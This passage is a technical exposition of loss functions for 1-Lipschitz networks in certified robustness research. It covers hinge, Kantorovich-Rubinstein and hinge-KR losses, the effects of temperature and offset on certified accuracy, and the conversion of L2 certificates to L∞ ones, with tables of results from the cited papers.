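Allowing any set of five classes may be too permissive, because a set could combine labels that nobody would confuse. Leino and Fredrikson offer a stricter version, affinity robustness, in which the user lists the groups of classes that may appear together. On EuroSAT, allowing "highway" and "river" to appear with any other class raised certified accuracy from 74.9% to 79.8%, and also allowing the two crop classes raised it to 81.9%. CIFAR-100 comes with 20 groups of five related classes. The relaxed network was trained without these groups, but 78% of its certified sets fell within one of them. Training with the groups as a requirement gave a certified accuracy of 32.3%, about halfway between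 those of the ordinary and relaxed networks.

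## Hinge and Kantorovich-Rubinstein losses

Lipschitz-margin training, GloRo and EMMA all build on cross-entropy and let training change the Lipschitz bound. In a 1-Lipschitz network the bound is fixed, so training can only improve the margin, and the loss can be defined directly on it.

### The hinge loss

For a training radius ε, the hinge loss on the certified margin is

max(0, √2 · ε − margin).

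The hinge loss is zero exactly when the prediction is correct and has a certified radius of at least ε. Otherwise it equals the required margin minus the actual margin. For a network with Lipschitz constant L, the required margin is √2 · L · ε. In the three-class example, where L is √1.5 and the margin is 0.40, the required margin at ε = 36/255 is 0.245, so the loss is zero. At ε = 72/255, the required margin is 0.489 and the loss is 0.089.

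Brau and colleagues trace this loss to early 1-Lipschitz networks, including those of Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019). Li and colleagues also trained their 2019 networks with a hinge loss. The networks of Anil, Lucas and Grosse use GroupSort, an activation function that sorts its inputs within small groups. MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two.

Each additional unit of margin lowers the loss by one unit until the margin reaches the target, whether the image is badly misclassified or almost certified. Further margin does not lower the loss, whereas with cross-entropy it would. Training can therefore concentrate on images that still lack a certificate, but the loss does nothing to enlarge a certified radius beyond ε. A network can reach zero loss with a radius of exactly ε at every image, even if the classes are much farther apart.

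Raising the target has its own drawback. If no image can reach the target, the cut-off never applies and the loss is √2 · ε − margin for every image. Minimizing the average loss then means maximizing the average margin. Misclassified images only add negative margins to that average, so training may accept some errors in exchange for larger margins elsewhere. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization* that, for two equally common classes, the hinge loss then becomes the Kantorovich-Rubinstein loss from optimal transport theory.

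### The Wasserstein distance and its dual

We can picture the two classes as piles of earth spread over the space of images, with the same total amount in each. A transport plan specifies how much earth to move from each place in one pile to each place in the other. The Wasserstein-1 distance W is the average distance the earth travels under the plan that minimizes it.

Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality expresses the same number without a plan:

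W = the largest value of (mean of f over the positive class) − (mean of f over the negative class),

where f can be any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Half of the proof is short. If a plan pairs a positive point x with a negative point z, then f(x) − f(z) is at most the distance between them. Averaging over all pairs shows that the difference in means can never exceed the average distance moved. The theorem adds that the best function and the cheapest plan reach the same value. For that function, f(x) − f(z) must equal the full distance for every pair in the plan, so f has a slope of exactly 1 along the line from z to x.

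The best function, the Kantorovich-Rubinstein (KR) function f, can also serve as a classifier that predicts the class from the sign of f(x), with a certified radius of |f(x)|. If the label y is +1 or −1, then y · f(x) is the certified radius for a correct prediction and minus that radius for a wrong one. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, call the mean of y · f(x) the mean certifiable robustness. For equally common classes, it is half the difference between the mean values of f on the two classes. The KR function, which maximizes this difference, therefore has the highest mean certifiable robustness of all 1-Lipschitz functions.

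The KR objective does not measure classification error. It also doesn't determine where the decision boundary lies, because adding a constant to f shifts both class means equally and leaves their difference unchanged. Serrurier and colleagues choose the constant that puts zero halfway between the two means.

### A one-dimensional example

An example with six points on a line shows how this classifier can fail. It uses two 1-Lipschitz functions, f(x) = x and a function g that rises with slope 1 up to x = −1, falls with slope 1 until x = 1, and then rises again.

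| x | Class | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −11 | negative | −11 | −9 |
| −10 | negative | −10 | −8 |
| −1 | positive | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | negative | 1 | −1 |
| 10 | positive | 10 | 8 |
| 11 | positive | 11 | 9 |

The function g classifies all six points correctly and has a mean certifiable robustness of 6. The function f misclassifies the two inner points, but its mean certifiable robustness is 6.67. Its value is 2 higher than g's at each of the four outer points and 2 lower at each of the two inner ones, so f does better under the KR loss.

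On these points, f is the only KR optimum up to an added constant. At any position between −11 and 11, a larger share of the negative class than of the positive class lies to the left, so a function that rises there increases the difference in means. Adding a constant to f cannot correct both errors, because the positive point at −1 always scores lower than the negative point at 1.

The problem gets worse if we fill the middle with a long run of alternating positive and negative points, because the best function still rises throughout and misclassifies about half of the run. Béthune and colleagues prove more generally that, for any error rate below one half, there are two non-overlapping classes on a line for which every KR optimum has at least that error rate.

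The hinge loss has the opposite weakness here, because it does not reward a certified radius beyond the target. With a target radius of 1, the loss is zero both for g and for g clipped to the range from −1 to 1, yet the clipped function certifies a radius of 1 at every point, while g certifies 8 or 9 at the outer points. With a target of 12, which neither f nor g reaches, the hinge loss is also lower for f, averaging 5.33 against 6 for g.

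### Combining the two losses

Serrurier and colleagues add the hinge loss to the KR loss and call the result hinge-KR, or hKR. For two classes, the network minimizes

The hinge-Kantorovich-Rubinstein loss is (mean of f over the negative class) − (mean of f over the positive class) + λ · (mean of max(0, m − y · f(x))).

The first two terms reward large scores of the correct sign, even for points already far from the boundary. The last term penalizes points on the wrong side or within a certified radius m of the boundary. The hinge margin m is a radius, with no factor of √2, because there is only one score. When the weight λ is 0, only the KR loss remains, and for very large λ the hinge loss dominates.

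In the example with m = 1, the KR terms add up to −13.33 for f and −12 for g, and the average hinge loss is 0.67 for f and zero for g. The accurate function g therefore has the lower hKR loss when λ exceeds 2. Its loss is also lower than that of its clipped version, whose KR terms add up to −2.

The loss makes sense only if the Lipschitz constant is bounded. In an unconstrained network, multiplying f by ten also multiplies the difference in means by ten, so training can lower the loss indefinitely without changing any predictions. Béthune and colleagues list both the KR and the hKR loss as divergent for such networks.

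### The relaxed transport problem

Serrurier and colleagues prove that minimizing the hKR loss is still the dual of an optimal transport problem, but with looser constraints. In the ordinary problem, every point sends or receives exactly its share of the mass. In the relaxed problem, a point can send or receive more, up to 1 + λ/2 times its share for equally common classes and the loss as written above. The plan minimizes the distance moved, minus 2m for each additional unit of mass.

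In the one-dimensional example with λ ≥ 2, the points at −1 and 1 count twice. The optimal plan pairs −11 and −10 with −1, and 1 with 10 and 11. The distances are 10, 9, 9 and 10, and each pair carries a third of a unit of mass, for a total of 12.67. Subtracting the correction of 0.67 leaves 12, which is the hKR loss of g with its sign reversed. Serrurier and colleagues explain that the relaxation puts more weight on the closest pairs, which are the hardest to classify.

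They also state that if the classes are more than 2m apart, every minimizer classifies perfectly, but this holds only when λ is large enough. They state it for every λ, including zero, where it contradicts the result of Béthune and colleagues. It also fails in the example when m is slightly below 1, because the classes are then more than 2m apart but f is still the best function for λ below 2.

They also show that, under a smoothness condition on the transport plan, at least one minimizer has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. If the slope is 1 all the way to the boundary, the certificate equals the true distance, as with signed distance classifiers.

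Serrurier and colleagues compare the losses on two moons, a standard test with two interleaved crescents of points. The crescents are easy to separate, but the KR classifier's score ranges for the two classes overlap, and its boundary cuts through the crescents. With the hKR loss, the scores no longer overlap, the boundary is close to the best one, and each point's score is close to its distance from that boundary.

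### Tests under attack

In the main experiment, Serrurier and colleagues trained networks to detect eyeglasses in face photographs from the CelebA dataset. They compared an adversarially trained network with three 1-Lipschitz networks, trained with hinge, cross-entropy and hKR losses. The hinge margin was 1 and λ was 50. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under three gradient-based attacks. FGSM takes a single step, PGD takes many, and Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

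| Attack | L2 size | Adversarial training | Hinge | Cross-entropy | hKR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.0% | 97.2% | 94.5% | 96.1% |
| FGSM | 2 | 90.5% | 86.8% | 81.4% | 87.4% |
| FGSM | 5 | 83.0% | 37.7% | 43.9% | 64.0% |
| PGD | 2 | 82.0% | 88.7% | 84.2% | 88.8% |
| PGD | 5 | 61.4% | 34.9% | 48.0% | 69.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2 | 32.1% | 80.8% | 79.0% | 88.6% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 5 | 13.2% | 29.5% | 32.8% | 56.4% |

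The hKR network did best under the two stronger attacks at both sizes, and its largest lead over the other 1-Lipschitz networks came at size 5. This fits the theory, because the KR terms keep enlarging scores that the hinge loss does not change. But the hinge network had a target radius of 1, while the attacks had sizes of 2 and 5. A hinge network with a larger margin would have come closer to the hKR network's results. Only 38% of the test images show eyeglasses, so a classifier that always predicts "no eyeglasses" would score about 62% at any attack size, more than the 56.4% in the last row.

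At size 2, the three attacks gave almost the same result on the hKR network. Serrurier and colleagues infer that the best attack follows the gradient, as it would if the score were a distance. At size 5, the results ranged from 56% to 70%, so a single gradient step was no longer close to the best attack.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the hKR networks were also more robust than the cross-entropy networks and than hinge networks with the same m. However, for the same m, the multi-class version of hKR trains for a certified radius of m, while the hinge loss of Li and colleagues trains for only m/√2, or about 0.71m.

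None of these results are certified accuracies. Serrurier and colleagues also scale the layers of their convolutional networks by an average factor, which they acknowledge is not a strict upper bound. The score |f(x)| is therefore not a proven radius for those networks, although it would be with a valid bound on each layer.

### More than two classes

For more than two classes, Serrurier and colleagues give each class its own 1-Lipschitz score and train it to separate that class from all the others. The hinge term penalizes a true-class score below m and any other score above −m. The network predicts the class with the highest score, and the certified radius is half the gap between the top two scores, as it is whenever each logit is 1-Lipschitz.

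This version works poorly with many classes. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) describes three problems. A training batch may contain few or no images of some classes, which slows learning. The true class's score counts less in the loss as the number of classes grows. The loss also depends on the batch size, because it compares class means within a batch.

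Their replacement computes the loss for each image separately. It gives the true class's score a constant weight and uses a softmax to divide an equal weight among the other classes' scores, so that the highest of them count most. On FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images in ten classes, this raised accuracy from 72.2% to 88.6%, close to the 88.5% of an unconstrained network. They add that the gain in accuracy comes with lower robustness.

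On ImageNet, a 1-Lipschitz version of ResNet-50 trained with the new loss reached 67% accuracy, and a version with twice as many parameters reached 70%. The unconstrained network reached 75%. These accuracies are high for 1-Lipschitz networks, but the hinge margin was only 0.05, while the smallest radius usually tested is 0.141. The two numbers are also in different units, because the inputs were not scaled to the range from 0 to 1. The paper gives no certified accuracy for these networks, and high clean accuracy with such a small target margin is little evidence of how large their certificates are.

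### Gradients as explanations

The 2022 paper is mainly about a different benefit of hKR, its effect on saliency maps. These maps show how strongly each pixel affects a network's score, and the simplest kind is the size of the gradient at each pixel. They are often noisy for ordinary networks. Serrurier and colleagues claim that networks trained with hKR produce much more meaningful ones, and they derive this from optimal transport.

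For a function that minimizes the hKR loss, they prove that the gradient at an image x points along the line to its partner in the transport plan, an image of the other class. If the function also separates the classes perfectly, then the point

x − f(x) · ∇f(x)

lies exactly on the decision boundary and is the nearest adversarial example. In the one-dimensional example, g has score 8 and slope 1 at x = 10, so the formula gives 2, where g is zero. The change that fools the classifier is then also a step towards a real member of the other class. Serrurier and colleagues therefore treat it as a counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have to be different for the network to answer B instead of A.

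A trained network only approximates the minimizer, so the claim also needs evidence. One measure is fidelity, the correlation between the importance of a group of pixels in the map and the drop in the score when noise replaces those pixels. Another is instability, how much the ranking of pixels changes between nearby images. The table compares simple gradient maps for hKR networks and unconstrained ones.

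| Dataset | Fidelity, hKR | Fidelity, unconstrained | Instability, hKR | Instability, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| CelebA (moustache) | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The hKR maps did better on all four datasets, though their fidelity was only very slightly higher on cats and dogs. The researchers also compared the ImageNet maps with the image regions that people consider important for recognizing an object. The hKR networks had alignment scores of 0.54 and 0.57, compared with 0.33 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.44 for one trained to match human judgements. This comparison is the strongest evidence for the claim, because it doesn't depend on how a network reacts to altered images.

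Other measures are less favourable. One test starts from a blank image and restores its pixels in order of importance. For the hKR network on CelebA, the gradient map ranked last of six explanation methods. In another test, each image contains a digit and a meaningless block, and a good map should assign no importance to the block. The hKR network did far better than an unconstrained one, but no better than an adversarially trained one. Of the most important 30% of pixels, 32.9% fell in the block for hKR and 29.9% for adversarial training.

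That last result suggests that clearer gradients may come from robustness in general rather than from the transport loss. The main comparisons cannot settle the question, because the hKR and unconstrained networks differ in their layers and activation functions as well as their loss. A 1-Lipschitz network trained with cross-entropy would be the natural control. The 2021 paper offers some visual evidence on this point. On CelebA, successful attacks on the hKR network drew or erased eyeglasses, while attacks on the hinge and cross-entropy networks produced visible noise that was hard to interpret.

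In theory, a step of f(x) · ∇f(x) reaches the boundary, but many of the published CelebA counterfactuals use steps 5 to 20 times as long. They therefore show the direction in which the network's answer changes, but not the smallest change that would alter it. Serrurier and colleagues report that the method does not produce meaningful counterfactuals on ImageNet, perhaps because transport between a thousand classes is hard to define.

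The networks were also less accurate on some tasks. For eyeglasses, accuracy fell from 96% to 80% on positive images and from 100% to 89% on negative images. Training took three to six times as long as for an unconstrained network.

### Certified accuracy and later uses

The evidence does not show that hKR certifies more images than a well-tuned cross-entropy loss. Béthune and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They trained small 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 with hinge, hKR and cross-entropy losses, using many settings of each, and plotted clean accuracy against robust accuracy. For a given architecture, changing the settings of any of the three losses traded one kind of accuracy for the other. Cross-entropy approaches the KR loss when the logits are divided by a very large temperature. If a comparison leaves cross-entropy at its default setting, an apparent difference between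 losses may therefore be due to tuning.

Most research on certified accuracy has continued to use cross-entropy. The 2026 overview of losses for 1-Lipschitz networks by Brau and colleagues omits hKR, though it covers the hinge loss, cross-entropy with an offset and a temperature, GloRo, EMMA, and a more recent loss that gives less weight to images with large margins.

The transport losses have been used where the score matters more than the predicted class. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Lunz and colleagues for reconstructing images from indirect measurements. It trains a 1-Lipschitz network to separate real images from crude reconstructions, then uses the network's score as a penalty when reconstructing new images. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) applies hKR to geometry, to learn a function that gives the signed distance from any point to an object's surface. With the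 hKR loss, a network can learn this function from labels that state only whether each sample point lies inside or outside the object.

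## Temperature, offset and other settings that trade accuracy for radius

Most research on 1-Lipschitz networks uses cross-entropy with two extra settings. Training subtracts an offset m from the true class's logit, so the network needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. It also divides all the logits by a temperature t before the softmax. Unlike an ordinary network, a 1-Lipschitz network cannot undo a change of temperature by enlarging its logits, so the temperature affects which images it certifies and at what radius.

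### Why the temperature matters

If an ordinary network trained with t = 10 has its last layer's weights multiplied by ten, the softmax receives the same numbers as with t = 1, and no prediction changes. The temperature may therefore affect how training proceeds, but it doesn't change how low the loss can go.

The loss of an ordinary network can usually keep falling indefinitely. Béthune and colleagues prove that if the cross-entropy on a training set with at least two classes approaches zero, the network's Lipschitz constant must grow without limit. This happens because two images with different labels are a fixed distance apart, but their scores have to move towards plus and minus infinity. On MNIST, the spectral norms of an ordinary network's weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

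If two inputs of opposite classes are a distance of 1 apart, a 1-Lipschitz network with a single output can give them scores that differ by at most 1. The best it can do is 0.5 for one input and −0.5 for the other. The average cross-entropy is then 0.474 at temperature t = 1 and 0.007 at t = 0.1. Béthune and colleagues prove that a 1-Lipschitz function with the lowest possible loss exists at every temperature, but which function that is can depend on the temperature.

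Their paper multiplies the logits by its temperature τ, whereas we divide them by t, so τ = 1/t and a low temperature in their paper is a high one here.

### How much more margin is worth

With two classes and no offset, widening the margin by a small amount lowers the loss at the rate

1 / (1 + exp(margin/t)),

if we also multiply the loss by t to keep its scale comparable across temperatures. This rate is the image's gradient weight, which determines how hard a training step pushes to widen its margin. With an offset, margin − m replaces the margin in the formula.

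| Margin | Certified radius | Weight at t = 1, no offset | Weight at t = 0.1, no offset | Weight at t = 0.25, offset √2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | none (misclassified) | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.0003 | 0.92 |
| 1.6 | 1.13 | 0.17 | below 0.0001 | 0.32 |

A margin of 0.4 is just enough to certify a radius of 72/255. At t = 0.1, training has almost stopped widening it, which is a problem if the aim is to certify 108/255. At t = 1, training still widens it, but a misclassified image with a margin of −0.4 counts only 1.5 times as much as a correct one with a margin of 0.4, compared with 55 times at t = 0.1.

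A high temperature can therefore favour larger margins on easy images over correct answers on hard ones. In the six-point example from the discussion of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein (KR) loss, cross-entropy is lower for the accurate function g when t is below about 8.6. Above that, it is lower for f, which misclassifies two points. The threshold depends on the distances in the data, because these limit the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network. If we multiplied every coordinate and score by ten, the threshold would be about 86.

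Béthune and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two classes that each consist of a large cluster with 90% of the points and a small one with 10%. The network fits the small clusters when t is low but ignores them as noise when t is high.

### The two extremes

As t approaches zero, t times the cross-entropy approaches

max(0, m − margin),

which is the hinge loss. Without an offset, only misclassified images then contribute, and Béthune and colleagues argue that the network approaches the highest possible accuracy on the training set. This works because a 1-Lipschitz function can separate any finite set of images, unless identical images have different labels. But the limit gives no reason to prefer a large certified radius to a tiny one, so a low temperature needs an offset to produce useful certificates.

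At the other extreme, the two-class loss for a single score f(x) and a label y of +1 or −1 is approximately

log 2 − y · f(x)/(2t)

before we multiply it by t. Minimizing it means maximizing the average of y · f(x), which is the mean certifiable robustness. Béthune and colleagues show that, with suitable scaling, the minimum loss approaches the negative Wasserstein distance between the classes. The network then behaves like the KR classifier and can be just as inaccurate.

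Two further effects appear when there are many classes. At a very high temperature, the softmax gives all the rivals nearly equal weight, so training widens the gap to the average rival instead of the runner-up, although only the closest competitors limit the certificate. The temperature also acts as a hidden offset. If all C − 1 rivals have the same logit, the loss equals a two-class loss whose offset is

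m + t · log(C − 1).

At t = 0.25, the hidden part is 0.55 for ten classes and 1.73 for a thousand. The real effect is smaller because most rival classes have logits far below the runner-up's, but settings that work on CIFAR-10 may require a much larger margin on ImageNet.

### Prach and Lampert's loss

The standard form of this loss comes from Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*. They introduced AOL layers, which rescale a weight matrix by a simple formula that guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Their loss is

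t · CrossEntropy(softmax((F − m · e_y)/t), y),

where F is the vector of logits and e_y is a vector with a 1 for the true class y and zeros elsewhere. The factor t in front cancels the 1/t that appears when we differentiate the softmax. Without it, changing t from 1 to 1/64 could make the gradients up to 64 times larger.

Training with an offset is Lipschitz-margin training with the Lipschitz constant L fixed at 1, so an offset of m corresponds to a training radius of m/√2. Brau and colleagues give √2 · L · ε as a typical offset for a target radius ε.

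Fixing L also removes the incentive to shrink it, an incentive that can lead Lipschitz-margin training to a constant function. A fixed offset doesn't change as the network becomes flatter. A steeper score still lowers the loss as long as the images lie, on average, on the correct side of the decision boundary.

Prach and Lampert chose m = √2, which corresponds to a training radius of 1, and t = 1/4. They explain that this temperature keeps the gradient close to its full size while an image's margin is below 1/2. In the two-class formula, the weight is 0.975 at a margin of 1/2, 0.5 at the target margin of √2, and 0.1 at a margin of 1.96, where the certified radius is 1.39.

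They then varied both settings together on their smallest network, trained on CIFAR-10. The table converts their offsets to training radii.

| Training radius | t | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1/64 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
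| 1 | 1/4 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 55.0% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 50.9% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 16 | 4 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

Clean accuracy falls steadily as the training radius grows, but certified accuracy rises and then falls. It peaks at a larger training radius when the test radius is larger. The best training radius in the table is 1/4 for a test radius of 36/255, and 4 for a test radius of 1. Some of the differences are too small to interpret. Prach and Lampert's main results for the same network and settings are 0.4 to 0.8 points lower than the row for a training radius of 1, so the difference between 63.0% and 62.6% at a test radius of 36/255 may be noise.

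The experiment scales m and t together, so it doesn't separate their effects. Multiplying both by s has the same effect on the loss as dividing every logit by s, apart from the loss's overall scale. The five rows are therefore equivalent to keeping m = √2 and t = 1/4 and training networks with Lipschitz constants of 16, 4, 1, 1/4 and 1/16.

In the last row, the offset is 22.6, far above any margin the network is likely to reach. Almost every image therefore has a weight near 1, so larger margins keep lowering the loss, and it behaves much like the KR loss. The network still classifies 48% of the images correctly instead of collapsing to a constant function.

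### What the settings explain

Béthune and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz networks have a reputation for inaccuracy partly because of the default setting t = 1, and not because of the constraint itself. The constraint excludes no classifier, since rescaling a network's logits doesn't change its predictions. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which requires memorizing the training set. With suitable loss settings, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 without residual connections, batch normalization or dropout.

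These results support the claim about clean accuracy, but they don't show that a network can have high accuracy and large certificates at once. In the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier, changing the loss settings increased one and reduced the other.

Different loss settings can therefore explain part of the difference in results between architectures. Prach and Lampert compare their largest AOL network with the 15-layer networks of Singla and colleagues, which use a different kind of orthogonal layer. The table also includes Prach and Lampert's smallest network, with a training radius of 1/4.

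| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues | 76.4% | 63.0% | 48.5% | 35.5% |
| Largest AOL network, training radius 1 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| Smallest AOL network, training radius 1/4 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% | 33.0% |

At a radius of 108/255, the largest AOL network leads Singla and colleagues' network by 13.5 points. With a smaller training radius, the AOL design gives almost the same results as theirs, so most of that lead probably comes from the loss settings rather than the layers.

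These settings can even hide years of progress. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduces a 1-Lipschitz architecture that beats earlier networks on CIFAR-10 in clean accuracy and in certified accuracy at 36/255 and 72/255. Without extra training data, however, its best certified accuracy at 108/255 is 45.9%, below the 49.0% of the 2022 AOL network. Hu and colleagues point out that the AOL network gives up accuracy elsewhere to reach this result.

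For a given architecture and training set, the loss settings determine the trade-off between clean accuracy and certified radius, but better architectures and more data can improve both. For example, the LipNeXt network with 64 million parameters has 81.5% clean accuracy and certifies 71.2%, 59.2% and 45.9% of images at the three radii. The smallest AOL network with a training radius of 1/4 is worse on all four measures.

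### Temperature and overfitting

The temperature also affects how well a network generalizes. Béthune and colleagues trained networks on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set at several temperatures. With a low t, the gap between training and validation accuracy was larger and took more images to close, whereas with a high t the gap was small but accuracy levelled off early. As t fell, the validation accuracy of the 1-Lipschitz networks approached that of an ordinary network, which overfitted severely.

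They support this with a theorem about classifiers that abstain when the score is smaller than a margin m. If the score is 1-Lipschitz, these classifiers have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension guarantees that enough training data will prevent overfitting. Because the bound doesn't depend on the architecture, Béthune and colleagues conclude that such a network can be any size without risk of overfitting, provided m is suitable.

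That conclusion is too strong in practice. The bound grows like (1/m)ⁿ, where n is the number of input dimensions, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. If m = 1 and every possible combination of pixel values counts as an image, the formula gives a number with thousands of digits, while the training set has 50,000 images.

LipNeXt, a 1-Lipschitz network, overfits when it is large. When Hu and colleagues increased its size from 64 million to 256 million parameters, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at radius 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. They report that certified accuracy keeps falling as the model grows further, and attribute this to the small dataset. After they added diffusion-generated images to the training set, a network with 512 million parameters had higher certified accuracy than the one with 256 million at all three radii tested. A large network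 may therefore need more training data, or a larger offset or temperature in its loss, than a small one.

### Rewarding or damping large margins

Other losses change the gradient weight more directly. Singla and colleagues' certificate regularization adds a reward for a larger certified radius to the cross-entropy. If the reward is γ times the radius for a correctly classified image and zero for a misclassified one, it raises the gradient weight of every correctly classified image by γ/√2, whatever the margin. With γ = 0.1, the weight at t = 1 increases from 0.40 to 0.47 for a margin of 0.4, and from 0.02 to 0.09 for a margin of 4. The reward therefore matters most for images to which cross-entropy gives little weight, much as the KR term does in the hinge-KR loss.

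The results above do not isolate the effect of this reward. An earlier 20-layer network from the same line of research, trained without certificate regularization, had the same clean accuracy as the 15-layer network (76.4%) but lower certified accuracy at radius 36/255 (61.9% versus 63.0%). However, the two networks also differ in depth and activation function.

The logit-annealing loss of Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) works in the opposite direction. Brau and colleagues explain that it reduces the push to increase margins that are already comfortably above the target, so the network can use its limited capacity for the other images. More generally, they describe losses for 1-Lipschitz networks as ways to allocate a fixed margin budget.

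The budget is limited because the certified neighbourhoods of images with different labels cannot overlap. If two such images are 0.6 apart, their certified radii can add up to at most 0.6. If both radii are 0.3, both images count towards certified accuracy at 72/255 (about 0.282). If the radii are 0.5 and 0.1, only the first image counts, although the average radius is the same. Rewarding an even larger radius for that image would not raise certified accuracy at 72/255, and could keep the other image from being certified.

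The focal loss, which comes from object detection, has a similar damping effect. It multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the true class. With β = 2, an image with p = 0.5 keeps 60% of its gradient weight, but one with p = 0.98 keeps only about a thousandth. A low temperature with an offset also makes the weight fall quickly once the margin exceeds the target, so damping is most useful at a higher temperature, where cross-entropy would otherwise keep increasing the margins of images that are already certified.

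Lai and colleagues introduced logit annealing together with a new type of orthogonal layer, in a network called BRONet. Hu and colleagues list BRONet as certifying 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255, compared with 69.8% for LiResNet. On Tiny ImageNet the figures are 29.0% and 26.2%. But at 108/255 on CIFAR-10, LiResNet is slightly ahead, with 42.9% to 42.5%. The networks differ in their layers as well as their loss, so these figures don't show how much logit annealing contributes. The LipNeXt experiments don't show this either, because Hu and colleagues tested changes to the optimizer, the activation function and the way the network mixes neighbouring pixels, but used the EMMA loss by default.

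### Training radius and test radius

We usually have to train a network with a larger radius than the one we test it at, partly because margins tend to be smaller on new images than on training images. Another reason is that the gradient weight falls gradually as an image's margin grows, so the margin may settle below the target when raising it further would add more loss on other images than it removes on that one.

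For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues set the maximum training radius to 1.5 times the test radius and trained separate LipNeXt models for the two test radii. The table shows their largest model, which has two billion parameters.

| Test radius | Maximum training radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at the test radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.21 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

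The model trained for the larger radius had 16 points lower clean accuracy than the other model. Hu and colleagues say only that the two models used different hyperparameters, including the training radius, so the drop is the combined effect of all the settings that differed.

The factor of 1.5 is not a general rule. In Prach and Lampert's experiment, the best training radius was about 1.8 times the test radius at 36/255, 3.5 times at 72/255, 2.4 times at 108/255 and 4 times at 1. These ratios are rough because the training radii tried were spaced by factors of four, and the temperature also changed. The losses also use the radius differently. EMMA limits the amount it adds to each rival logit to what the network can already certify, whereas a fixed offset requires the full margin for every image.

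### Choosing settings for a target radius

These results suggest a procedure for a 1-Lipschitz network with a fixed offset:

1. Choose the test radius ε, and convert it to the scale of the network's inputs. If a program divides pixel values by 0.25 before they reach the network, a radius of 0.141 becomes 0.565.
2. Start with a training radius of 1.5 · ε, which gives an offset of m = √2 · 1.5 · ε.
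3. Set t to about m/5.7, the ratio that Prach and Lampert used. For ε = 36/255, this gives m ≈ 0.30 and t ≈ 0.053.
4. Double and halve m and t together, and keep the pair with the highest certified accuracy at ε on validation images.
5. Hold m fixed and vary t alone, since the best ratio may depend on the number of classes and the size of the network.

The training loss cannot be used to choose these settings, because changing m or t changes its scale. It is better to choose them on validation images than on test images, as Prach and Lampert did. If several settings certify nearly the same share of images at ε, the choice between them can be based on clean accuracy.

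The ratio of certified to clean accuracy helps show whether to raise or lower m and t. At a test radius of 36/255, Prach and Lampert's network with a training radius of 1/16 certified only 57% of the images it classified correctly. A ratio this low suggests that m and t are too small. With a training radius of 16, the ratio was 94%, but clean accuracy had fallen to 48%. More margin could then add very little certified accuracy, and a smaller m and t would probably certify more images. The best setting for this test radius gave a ratio of 81%. The ratio should be lower for larger test radii, and for a radius of 1 it was 52% at the best setting.

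Gradient weights give an earlier warning. If nearly all training images have weights close to zero while many validation images lack certificates at ε, the network has met the training target, but its margins do not carry over to new images. A larger offset, a higher temperature or more data may help. If nearly all the weights stay close to 1 until the end of training, the offset is too large for the network to reach, and the loss gives images that already have a certificate about the same weight as those that still need one.

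## Certificates against L∞ perturbations

The certified radii so far are measured in the L2 norm. Many robustness tests instead limit the L∞ norm of the perturbation, usually to 2/255 or 8/255 on CIFAR-10. We can convert any L2 certificate into an L∞ one, but the converted radius is usually far too small for a test at 8/255.

### Converting between norms

If each of an image's d values changes by at most ρ, the L2 size of the whole change is at most √d · ρ. An L2 certified radius of r therefore guarantees an L∞ radius of only

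r/√d.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4. An L2 radius of 108/255 therefore certifies an L∞ radius of about 1.9/255. Certifying an L∞ radius of 8/255 this way would take an L2 radius of 1.74, about four times 108/255.

No better conversion exists without more information about the network. A perturbation that changes every value by ρ has an L2 size of √d · ρ, and the L2 certificate covers it only if that size is below r. The classifier may be robust to L∞ perturbations much larger than the converted radius. For a linear score w · x + b, the distance to the decision boundary is |w · x + b| / ‖w‖₂ in L2 and |w · x + b| / ‖w‖₁ in L∞. These distances differ by a factor of √d if all the weights have the same magnitude, but they are equal if only one weight is nonzero.

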